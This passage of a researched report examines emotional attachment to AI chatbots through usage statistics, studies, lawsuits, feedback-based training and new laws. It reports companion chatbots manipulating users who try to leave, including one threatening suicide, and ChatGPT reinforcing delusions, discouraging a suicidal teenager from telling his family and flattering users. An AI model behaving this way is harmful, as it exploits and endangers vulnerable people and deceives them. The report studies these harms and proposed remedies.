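In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to ChatGPT (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The company was looking for worrying attachment, such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

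ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the newsletter Platformer calculated that 0.15% meant 1.2 million people. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at the rates they found for Claude, a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

These multiplications are correct, but they also multiply any error in the original rate. Suppose a fraction p of users are truly attached in the relevant way, and a classifier catches a fraction s of them while wrongly flagging a fraction f of everyone else. The share it flags is

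s·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose the classifier catches 80% of real cases and flags 0.15% of users. If it never raises a false alarm, the true share is about 0.19%, or 1.5 million of 800 million people. If it wrongly flags one ordinary user in a thousand, the true share is about 0.06%, or 500,000 people. An error rate that would be excellent for most purposes therefore cuts the estimate by two-thirds. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its measurements to medical tests for rare diseases, and it warns that its estimates may change significantly.

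Either number would be large enough to matter, but neither measures how many of these people became attached because of ChatGPT, how many would otherwise have been attached to something else, or how many are better off for being attached.

### Why companies' figures can't be compared

Severe attachment appeared in 1 of every 1,200 Claude conversations, or 0.08%. This can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15%, which is a share of users, not conversations. Suppose everyone had 20 conversations with Claude a week. If the conversations with severe attachment all came from people who were attached in every conversation, those people would make up 0.08% of users, about half of OpenAI's figure. If these conversations were scattered at random, about 1.7% of users would have at least one, about 11 times OpenAI's figure.

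The definitions also differ. Opus rated attachment as severe when a user's sense of identity had become bound up with the chatbot, whereas OpenAI looked for damage to the rest of the person's life. Even the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to sensitive messages for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Rates also depend on what people use a chatbot for. If many use it for programming, its overall rate of emotional conversation will be low, however it treats the people who confide in it. Companion apps could have much higher rates than either assistant.

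A single company's figures may not be comparable over time either. Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations were emotional in 2025 and that 6% sought personal guidance in 2026, but the later category includes questions about careers and money, so the figures don't show that emotional use doubled. Small changes in wording can also shift the results. In Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers, some questions that correctly sorted a public collection of conversations produced misleading categories when applied to conversations with Claude.

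Sharma and colleagues have published their classifier prompts, so another company could run them on its own records and report the share of conversations they flag. The two companies' figures would then use the same definition and unit. Researchers would still have to assign similar people to each chatbot to learn whether one causes more attachment than another.

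## Surveys, interviews and individual cases

Conversation records don't show what happens after the user closes the app. Only the user, or someone close to them, can say whether they slept well, rang a friend or lay awake missing a companion that an update had changed. Researchers use surveys to ask many people a few questions about such effects, and interviews to ask fewer people in more detail. News reports and court documents describe the worst outcomes in detail but are little help in estimating how common they are.

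Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional purposes depend on what the survey asks. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites a poll that puts the share at 27%, but that poll counted personal matters of any kind, including relationship advice.

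### Companionship and wellbeing

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 US adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, 237 of whom also donated chat records. The Stanford-led study's wellbeing score combined questions on life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging.

The researchers identified companionship use in three ways, and it was associated with lower wellbeing in each case. The table gives regression coefficients, adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and time on the app. In the last two columns, a negative number means the link between companionship use and lower wellbeing was stronger among people who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more.

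| Sign of companionship use | Link with wellbeing | Change with intensity of use | Change with self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| User named it as their main purpose | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| User's description of the relationship | −0.32 | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of donated chats | −0.27 | −0.13 (not significant) | Not estimated |

The first coefficient is about as large as the one for being single (−0.47), so the difference isn't trivial. The results for intensity and self-disclosure are less certain because they appeared with only one measure of companionship.

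Among people who used Character.AI mainly for purposes other than companionship, heavier use was associated with higher wellbeing (a coefficient of 0.30). Among people who wanted companionship, heavy users reported about the same wellbeing as light users (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01), but those who confided more in the chatbot reported lower wellbeing (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30).

But unhappiness can also lead people to confide. In the donated records, 60.8% of the high-disclosure conversations involved emotional distress and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. People in that state would probably have scored low on wellbeing even if they hadn't confided in a chatbot. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the low wellbeing or the confiding came first.

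The title of Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further than the survey. People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots for companionship, but the link between companionship use and low wellbeing was no stronger for them than for anyone else. The survey found no sign that companions make up for a lack of friends or that they harm isolated people more than others.

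In their own words, many participants described emotional support, less loneliness and better moods. Others described excessive use, emotional dependence and withdrawal from people. Some worried that the chatbot had changed what they expected of human relationships.

### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

Surveying the same people repeatedly gives a better idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. At any given time, 26–30% were using chatbots socially, which included seeking company and asking for advice on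 life decisions.

People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who increased their social use of chatbots also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size. He said the pattern suggested a feedback loop but cautioned against the word "spiral", because something else in people's lives might be increasing both isolation and chatbot use.

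The second half of the loop, in which chatbot use predicts loneliness, appeared only when Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict a significant loss of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so a year of chatbot use wouldn't be expected to shift it much. That explanation is reasonable, but a chance result on the single question would produce the same pattern, and Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory.

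The researchers also asked about events such as moving house, a break-up or the birth of a child. None of these predicted more chatbot use, which makes some alternative explanations less likely. The researchers could still have missed an illness or a slow falling-out with friends.

Other researchers have found the same association. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that links loneliness and chatbot use in both directions. However, surveys can share the same weakness, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

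### Users who try to leave

Interviews can explain what a coefficient of −0.31 might mean in someone's daily life. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Most also shared excerpts from their chats, so the researchers could read what the companions had written.

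Many of the messages made it hard for users to leave. Companions coaxed users into continuing, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship without being asked. Some begged for love or began unwanted sexual exchanges. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship.

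The excerpts show that commercial companions send such messages to real users, as well as in the simulated farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested. They don't show how often this happens, because Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online, and participants chose which excerpts to share. The researchers connect the messages to the companies' need for profit, but neither the excerpts nor the simulated farewells can show whether training on user feedback produced them.

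### What teenagers write

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied a larger group whose ages were less certain. They narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930 that seemed to come from teenagers and discussed relationships with chatbots. They used a language model to infer the writers' ages from clues such as mentions of school or parents. Its results matched the evaluation labels about 91% of the time, but nobody verified the writers' ages.

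The writers valued companion chatbots for comfort and recognition, and for the chance to explore who they were or rehearse a relationship. They also described neglecting schoolwork, replacing friends with the chatbot and depending on it emotionally. Teenagers in an earlier study from the same university had similar complaints. They blamed their dependence for lost sleep, falling grades and strained relationships, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*.

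These posts can't show whether benefits or problems are more common among teenagers. The keyword search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or overuse with recovery, and the model that extracted quotations was instructed to prioritise dependence and difficulty stopping. A contented teenager who chats for ten minutes after homework has little reason to post, and a post about it would probably not have passed the filter.

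Rehearsal is one benefit researchers have tested directly. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. The half who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who used the AI for something unrelated. The chatbot's optimistic responses didn't affect how participants rated the real conversation. Dunn thinks the chatbot mainly helps people work out how to begin.

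### Signs of overreliance in transcripts

Users' accounts tend to mix overreliance on a companion with the harm that results. Nguyen and colleagues tried to separate the two. They define emotional overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. Relational harm is the damage that may follow, such as withdrawal from other people. Five annotators looked for both in 114 transcripts that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika donated.

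At least one of 14 overreliance behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the transcripts, and signs of harm appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%). A single message was enough for a transcript to count towards the first figure. About 9.8% of users' messages contained one of the behaviours, and if these messages were scattered at random, 64% of conversations with only ten user messages would include at least one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend responding to patterns that recur and combine, not to isolated signs.

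Their harm figure could be too low or too high. A transcript shows only the harm that a user mentions to the chatbot, so it would miss someone who quietly stopped seeing friends. A user who tells a chatbot about a deteriorating friendship may also be describing a problem that the chatbot didn't cause. Half of the chat histories with dates covered no more than about two and a half hours, which leaves little time to observe reliance developing.

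### De Freitas's theory of attachment and caregiving

A psychological theory could help explain why some people find a companion so hard to give up. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, proposes attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and the people who look after them. Much research on chatbots uses "attachment" for any felt bond. Attachment theory is stricter and looks for four markers:

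- proximity maintenance, or wanting to stay close to the other party;
- separation distress when the other party is absent or lost;
- a safe haven, meaning that the person turns to the other party for comfort when upset;
- a secure base, meaning that the relationship gives the person the confidence to explore and act independently.

De Freitas argues that all four appear in companion use. Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than every human relationship they were asked about, except one with a family member. They also expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. As evidence of the safe haven, he cites the trials in which 15 minutes with a chatbot relieved loneliness, and a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from taking their own lives.

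De Freitas calls companion chatbots "hyper" attachment objects because they combine features that usually come separately. A companion replies at any hour, seems to understand and almost never judges, whereas a celebrity can't reply and a friend is sometimes busy or critical. Users tend to reward these qualities, so training on their feedback could strengthen them, although De Freitas doesn't test this.

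The evidence doesn't extend to chatbots in general. ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below all their human relationships, and active Replika users are the people who liked the app enough to stay. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a secure base, which relies partly on the six-week trial of Flourish, is the most tentative.

The more original part of De Freitas's theory concerns caregiving. People want comfort when they are distressed, but they also want to comfort others who seem distressed. A companion that says it exists only for the user appeals to this second motive. Leaving then becomes harder, because the user would lose a source of comfort and also abandon someone who appears to need them. De Freitas suggests that this could also draw people away from friends and family, if they give the chatbot the care they would otherwise give to others.

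De Freitas's own experiment on farewells offers little support for this, since guilt explained none of the extra time participants stayed. But those participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. The teenagers' posts are closer to the situation he has in mind, and Namvarpour and colleagues found that knowing the companion was artificial didn't prevent guilt or a sense of obligation. Chen and Hiniker's participants also encountered repeated appeals for care. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will keep people longer as they grow more attached. Researchers could test this by randomly varying both the appeals and the level of attachment.

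### Doubts about attachment and addiction

A review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* is more sceptical. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, the reviewers accept that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but they found that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They describe people's involvement as a wide spectrum.

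The two positions differ less than they seem to. De Freitas draws his four markers from several studies of different people, which shows that each can occur but not that they occur together in one person as a lasting bond. A person can also seek comfort from a chatbot and miss it when it changes without depending on it as a child depends on a parent. De Freitas has shown that attachment theory is a useful source of hypotheses, but it is still unclear whether these relationships are attachments in the full sense.

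Poor measurement makes the question harder to settle. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that terms were inconsistent and that researchers often didn't measure what they said they were studying. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that some scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. On such a scale, someone who can't write a report without ChatGPT could score as high as someone who depends on it emotionally. Other scales measure strong attachment but include no signs of dependence.

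The users' problems can still be real. A student who stays up until four in the morning with a companion chatbot and fails an exam has been harmed, whether or not a clinician would call it addiction. The label matters more for treatment and for estimates of how many people are affected.

### Grief after an update

Companies sometimes change or withdraw a companion chatbot overnight, which gives researchers a natural experiment on how users respond to loss. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which many users found colder. De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% among Replika users and from 20% to 33% among ChatGPT users.

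People described a chatbot that was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% of those on Replika and 15% of those on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". Such terms don't establish a diagnosis, and people who post on a forum about a chatbot are probably more enthusiastic than most users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in ways other than warmth, and some of the anger may have been about those differences.

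Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after the companion app Soulmate closed. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can make people more resilient but also leaves them exposed to whatever the company does next.

### When objections are feedback

GPT-5 was safer than the model it replaced, according to the available evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, worked with a team of Stanford psychiatrists to compare the two models. The team found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. Researchers at MIT also found that it did much better in simulated crises, but improved less when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

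Some users complained that they had lost a friend. In mid-October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company moved to make ChatGPT friendlier again. Customers could now choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

In the Reddit posts, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to long for its earlier version and to express poor mental health. The users who object most strongly to a safer model may therefore include those it was meant to protect. This is a dilemma for a developer that learns from its users, because these users' complaints, thumbs-downs and cancelled subscriptions are also feedback, and a company that acts on that feedback will tend to restore what it has just removed.

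Heavy users also supply more of the feedback per person. Suppose strongly attached people make up 0.15% of users, but each sends 20 times as many messages as other users and rates the same share of them. They would supply about 3% of all ratings. People whom the old model harmed may not offset these ratings, because some are too ill to complain and others still believe what it told them.

But it would be wrong to dismiss the objections as symptoms of dependence. An isolated person who got through bad evenings with GPT-4o and came to no harm lost something valuable when it changed. We can't tell from an angry post whether its writer was dependent on the model or was right that the new one was worse company. Shortly before GPT-4o was retired, 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share is too small to noticeably affect an average, but given ChatGPT's size, it could represent several hundred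 thousand people.

### The count of mental health crises

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the first sign of trouble at OpenAI came in March 2025, when Altman and other leaders received a stream of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, the company was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress.

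The reporters later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In other conversations they describe, ChatGPT told a mother in Maine that she could talk to spirits, and an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

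These cases show that ChatGPT reinforced delusions when it should have questioned them. They can't show how often this happened, since reporters find only the cases that somebody tells them about, or how many of these people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With a user base that large, many people will talk to ChatGPT during a crisis it didn't cause. It could still make the crisis worse, and a doctor who knew the patient beforehand could judge that better than someone reading the transcript.

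The link to training on feedback is plausible but indirect. The flattering update of April 2025 lasted only a few days, so it can't explain crises that developed over the spring and summer, though user feedback had shaped GPT-4o before then. Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Her judgement is about the general approach, and nobody has traced a particular delusional reply to a particular training signal.

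### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University team that is using court documents to study how an ordinary exchange can develop into an unhealthy attachment. These documents show private conversations in detail that outsiders rarely see, but they come only from cases of alleged harm, and each side selects material that supports its case.

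In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary, she alleged that he became deeply attached to one of the app's characters, withdrew from other activities and experienced the chatbot as a romantic partner before he died by suicide. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial tested whether the chatbot caused his death. The alleged attachment and withdrawal would be harmful whatever produced the character's replies. The allegations don't establish that training on user feedback made the character romantic, and on Character.AI the description a creator writes for a character can be enough to make it romantic.

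Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024 and started talking to it about suicide in March 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family, and that it gave him dangerous information shortly before he died. That August, his parents filed a wrongful-death lawsuit claiming that the conversations, which are well documented, caused his death. OpenAI later acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but it denied responsibility for his death in a court filing in November 2025.

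Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update that added thumbs ratings to its training, so that update played no part in his death. Earlier training on users' choices may have made the model he used more validating and easier to confide in. But safeguards that weaken over a long conversation are a separate fault, which could also occur in a chatbot that was never trained on user ratings. A court could therefore hold OpenAI liable without deciding whether user feedback contributed to his death.

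## Ways to keep the benefits and limit the harm

Developers can try to prevent harm without settling what caused it in the past. They can change the feedback they train on, test models before release, or change the product around the model, and governments can require some of this. Researchers have tested few of these measures on real users, so most of the evidence for them is indirect.

### Ratings given later

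*RLHS* (2025) proposes that people rate a chatbot's reply after they learn how things turned out. Someone who has just received advice can only guess whether it will work, and the reply influences that guess, so a confident reply can earn a high rating just by raising expectations. Ratings given after the outcome is known depend less on those expectations. The paper also argues theoretically that this kind of hindsight generally brings training closer to what users need.

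Waiting to see how a chatbot's advice turns out is slow, so one method simulates the outcome. A model predicts what would follow from the advice, and an evaluator considers that prediction when rating the reply. The ratings therefore depend on the accuracy of the predictions. A model can probably predict what happens to a traveller whose booking doesn't exist, but not how a quarrel between two sisters will end.

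An invented example shows how much the timing of ratings can matter. A woman has quarrelled with her sister. Reply A tells her she did nothing wrong. Reply B sympathises but suggests she ring her sister and admit her part in the quarrel. Many people in her position each rate one of these replies from 0 to 10 on the day, and again a month later.

| Reply | Average rating on the day | Average rating a month later |
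|---|---|---|
| A: "You did nothing wrong" | 8 | 4 |
| B: Sympathy, and a suggestion to ring | 6 | 7 |

If the later rating has weight w and the first has weight 1 − w, reply A scores 8 − 4w and reply B scores 6 + w, so reply B scores higher only if w is above 0.4. A company that gave the later rating a weight of 0.25 would still train its chatbot to give reply A.

The company would also miss many of the later ratings, especially from the people the reply helped most. Suppose half the people who got reply B made up with their sisters and would rate it 9, while the rest would rate it 5. If those who made up have less reason to open the app and answer only a quarter as often, the average the company sees falls from 7 to 5.8. The later rating then needs a weight above 0.53 for reply B to have the higher combined score.

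Delayed ratings also don't help when a reply has permanently changed someone's mind. A woman who now believes that her sister is malicious may rate the reply that convinced her even higher after a month. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users still gave above-average ratings when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Delayed ratings should work best when people eventually find out whether the advice was good, such as after a job interview or a repair.

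Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that timing matters with real users too, since the extra appeal of relationship-seeking chatbots faded over the month. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

### Wellbeing in place of return visits

A company could also measure success by asking people about loneliness, sleep or time with friends instead of counting return visits. Someone who left the app because their life had improved would then count as a success.

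A monthly questionnaire can't show which of several hundred replies helped, so it is a poor signal for training on individual replies. It is much better suited to comparing whole versions of a chatbot. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a company would need about 6,300 completed questionnaires for each version. That would be a lot for a university to collect, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would need answers from only a tiny fraction of them.

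The questionnaire raises a privacy problem, since many users won't want to give the company information about their mental health. A chatbot trained directly on the answers could also learn to cheer people up shortly before they filled it in, or to persuade them that they were doing better than they were. Using the answers only to choose between versions of the chatbot would weaken that incentive, though repeated choices could still gradually favor versions that behave this way.

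### Limiting the weight of user ratings

The simplest change is to make users' ratings count for less. When Meta compared reward weights, the version with the lower weight on hearts lost much less helpfulness than the version with the higher weight.

Giving user ratings a low weight doesn't guarantee that they have a small effect, though. Suppose two replies to a lonely user are equally accurate and equally safe. They get the same scores for accuracy and safety, so user ratings alone determine which one training favours, and the low weight limits only how strongly. Conversations about feelings often have no correct answer to score, so user ratings may have the most influence where unearned warmth is most likely to do harm.

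Developers could also use thumbs-downs to find faults and give thumbs-ups little or no weight. OpenAI considers the thumbs signal useful partly because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Relying mainly on thumbs-downs would still penalise some honest replies, since people dislike being told they are wrong, and it would miss replies that gave users a false belief they were grateful for.

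Every version of this remedy makes the chatbot somewhat less comforting as well as less flattering, because users' heart reactions to Meta's chatbot increased most in conversations about relationships and companionship. The remedy also doesn't change A/B testing, so a company could still end up with a flattering chatbot by releasing whichever version users liked best.

### Tests that can stop a release

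Before April 2025, the tests that could block an OpenAI launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. After withdrawing the flattering update, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could also block a launch. It committed to acting on testers' impressions even when A/B test results looked good, and planned an "alpha" phase to let volunteers try some models early.

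This rule, applied strictly, might have stopped the April update, since testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the company that would be hurt by a delay still judges the evidence.

OpenAI has since added tests for emotional reliance. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update that led to 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI made the update with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. In the new reliance test, a language model judges whether a reply breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. Because the test covers only ChatGPT's replies, it doesn't measure whether users become dependent.

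The most recent results are for users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the emotional reliance test and five others, with teen protections switched on for both models. OpenAI chooses hard cases for these tests, so the results don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

To estimate how a new model will behave in ordinary use, OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, replaces the last reply with one from the new model and has a classifier look for violations. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used this method to predict that the share of replies breaking its mental health policy would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02%. The prompts are realistic, but the method can't detect a problem that builds up over weeks, because the simulation ends before the user can answer. The card also includes mental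 health tests with adversarial simulated users, though its main table of safety scores leaves out emotional reliance.

Sycophancy scores have improved too. On the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand, *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists a prevalence score of 14.5 for GPT-4o and scores of 5.2 and 4 for two versions of GPT-5. But those models are more than a year old, and the independent *FIGS* test found that much newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, were still often sycophantic with an ordinary prompt.

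Outsiders can test companion apps without the companies' help. The farewell test by De Freitas and colleagues would be a good one to run regularly because it needs only 200 conversations per app and gives a clear result. If an update cut manipulative replies from 31% to 15%, for example, repeating the test would very probably detect the change. A company might fix only how its app responds to goodbyes, much as extra safety training in Williams and colleagues' simulation improved test scores more than behaviour. Testers could reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly.

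### Breaks, memory and goodbyes

Break reminders interrupt a long session so that the user can decide whether to go on. OpenAI shows them to teenagers who use ChatGPT for extended periods, and several laws require them. They are easy to add, but they address the length of a session, and people can become attached through short sessions. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people became sadder about parting from a chatbot that they used for five to ten minutes a day. A reminder set for three hours, as in New York's law, would never have appeared in those sessions.

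Reminders that the chatbot is a machine may do little, because most users already know. The teenagers' posts and Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that knowing this doesn't stop people from feeling obliged to a chatbot or being swayed by its flattery.

Limiting a chatbot's memory would probably do more to reduce its agreement with users than their attachment to it. Models agreed more when they had a description of the user, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial, memory didn't make people like the chatbot more. Limiting memory also makes the chatbot less useful, and sometimes less safe. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a chocolate bar containing peanuts the next. Under New York's new law, the chatbot may not be allowed to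 use what it learned the day before. A better rule would let a chatbot keep facts that protect the user, but not opinions it might later use to flatter them.

Making it easy for users to end a conversation has the most direct evidence behind it. The wellness app Flourish already uses no manipulative farewells, and in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, even the most effective one kept users little more than a minute longer. Companies would therefore lose little use if their chatbots simply said goodbye when users did.

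Parting with a chatbot for good is hard to make painless, and some participants in Kirk and colleagues' study felt worse after saying goodbye. A company that plans to withdraw a companion could at least give users notice, which might spare them the shock of finding it suddenly replaced by a different character.

### Adults who want a warmer chatbot

Personality settings let users choose a chatbot's manner. OpenAI argued in April 2025 that no single default could suit every ChatGPT user.

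There is a good case for letting adults choose between a warm chatbot and a neutral one. A widower who knows he is talking to a program may still prefer one that asks about his day. Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that choosing an AI is part of what makes its support work. Imposing a neutral tone on everyone would take comfort away from people who have come to no harm.

However, using a setting can change the preference that justified it. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer chatbots left people more interested in AI companionship, and in Shi and colleagues' experiments a single conversation was enough to shift people's preferences towards AI. If the widower turns the warmth up in January and still wants it in June, the company can't tell from the setting whether he is satisfied or whether five months of warmth have changed what he wants from companionship.

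If a user's preferences have changed, a company can't treat continued use of a setting as proof that the setting is good for them, though the change doesn't prove harm either.

A reasonable compromise would be to let adults choose a chatbot's tone but not how readily it agrees with them. A chatbot could then be affectionate and still tell a widower that he is wrong about his daughter. Because training for warmth can also make a model more agreeable and less accurate, companies would need to test every personality they offer, not only the default, for agreeableness and accuracy. They could also ask users to confirm their choice of tone every few months, but not during an emotional conversation.

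### Company principles

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April 2025 update. But a principle affects a chatbot only through training and testing, and at the time no release test covered sycophancy.

In its September 2026 system card, OpenAI says that its models should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships" with users of any age. It also trains the models not to engage in romantic role-play with users who are, or seem to be, under 18, and not to present themselves to these users as a substitute for relationships with people. Adults can therefore still have a romantic conversation, as long as the chatbot doesn't encourage them to depend on it.

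Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct that the company trains for. Under it, Claude should avoid sycophancy and shouldn't foster engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This could include the widower's reliance, but Claude would have to judge whether he would endorse it.

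Two to three months after the constitution appeared, Anthropic's own classifier still found sycophancy in a quarter of the conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance about relationships. Newer models did better, but the result shows that a model can fall well short of a principle even when its developer sincerely holds it and tests for it.

### California and New York

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). For users they know are minors, operators must also show a break reminder every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

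According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft of the law required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. The enacted law does not include this requirement.

In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It requires operators to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, so it will probably cover some general assistants too.

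The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), restricts several of the behaviours that feedback can reward. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often;
- claiming to have emotions or a special understanding of the child;
- expressing romantic interest;
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support;
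- using excessive praise or flattery.

By default, the chatbot must not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and a child may use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Information needed for a child's safety doesn't count as memory under the law, so a chatbot in California could presumably remember the peanut allergy. Larger operators must also commission independent audits, the first by 2029.

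The law removes SB 243's rules for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new safeguards don't start until 1 July. On a plain reading, California will have no rule on break reminders for children between those dates.

New York's 2025 law is closer to SB 243. According to the New York State Senate's summary, it requires a procedure for users at risk of suicide or self-harm and a notice that the chatbot isn't human. The notice must appear at least once a day and in chats lasting more than three hours.

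The state's newer law is much stricter. The governor signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve features that operators may not offer to anyone under 18. These include claiming to have emotions, flattering the user, giving personal opinions, asking unprompted questions about feelings, and using personal information from a previous session or from more than 12 hours earlier. Operators may offer these features to adults only after checking their age.

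Some of these rules could prevent good replies as well as bad ones. In another example Brinsa cites from the Future of Privacy Forum, a child confides in a chatbot and it replies that it is proud of them. A court might see this as harmless support or as flattery that the law forbids. California asks for reasonable measures, but New York's ban applies "at any point" in a conversation, so a single bad reply might break the law. A cautious company may respond by making its chatbot respond coldly to every child, including those who have nobody else to confide in.

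The New York law also bans replies that optimise engagement at the expense of a chatbot's safety guardrails. The Business Council of New York State calls this clause "vague and circular" because it doesn't distinguish optimising engagement from giving a helpful answer. The objection is fair, because a prosecutor reading a transcript would struggle to tell whether a warm reply came from optimisation, and a company with weak guardrails would find it easier to comply.

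### China and the Federal Trade Commission

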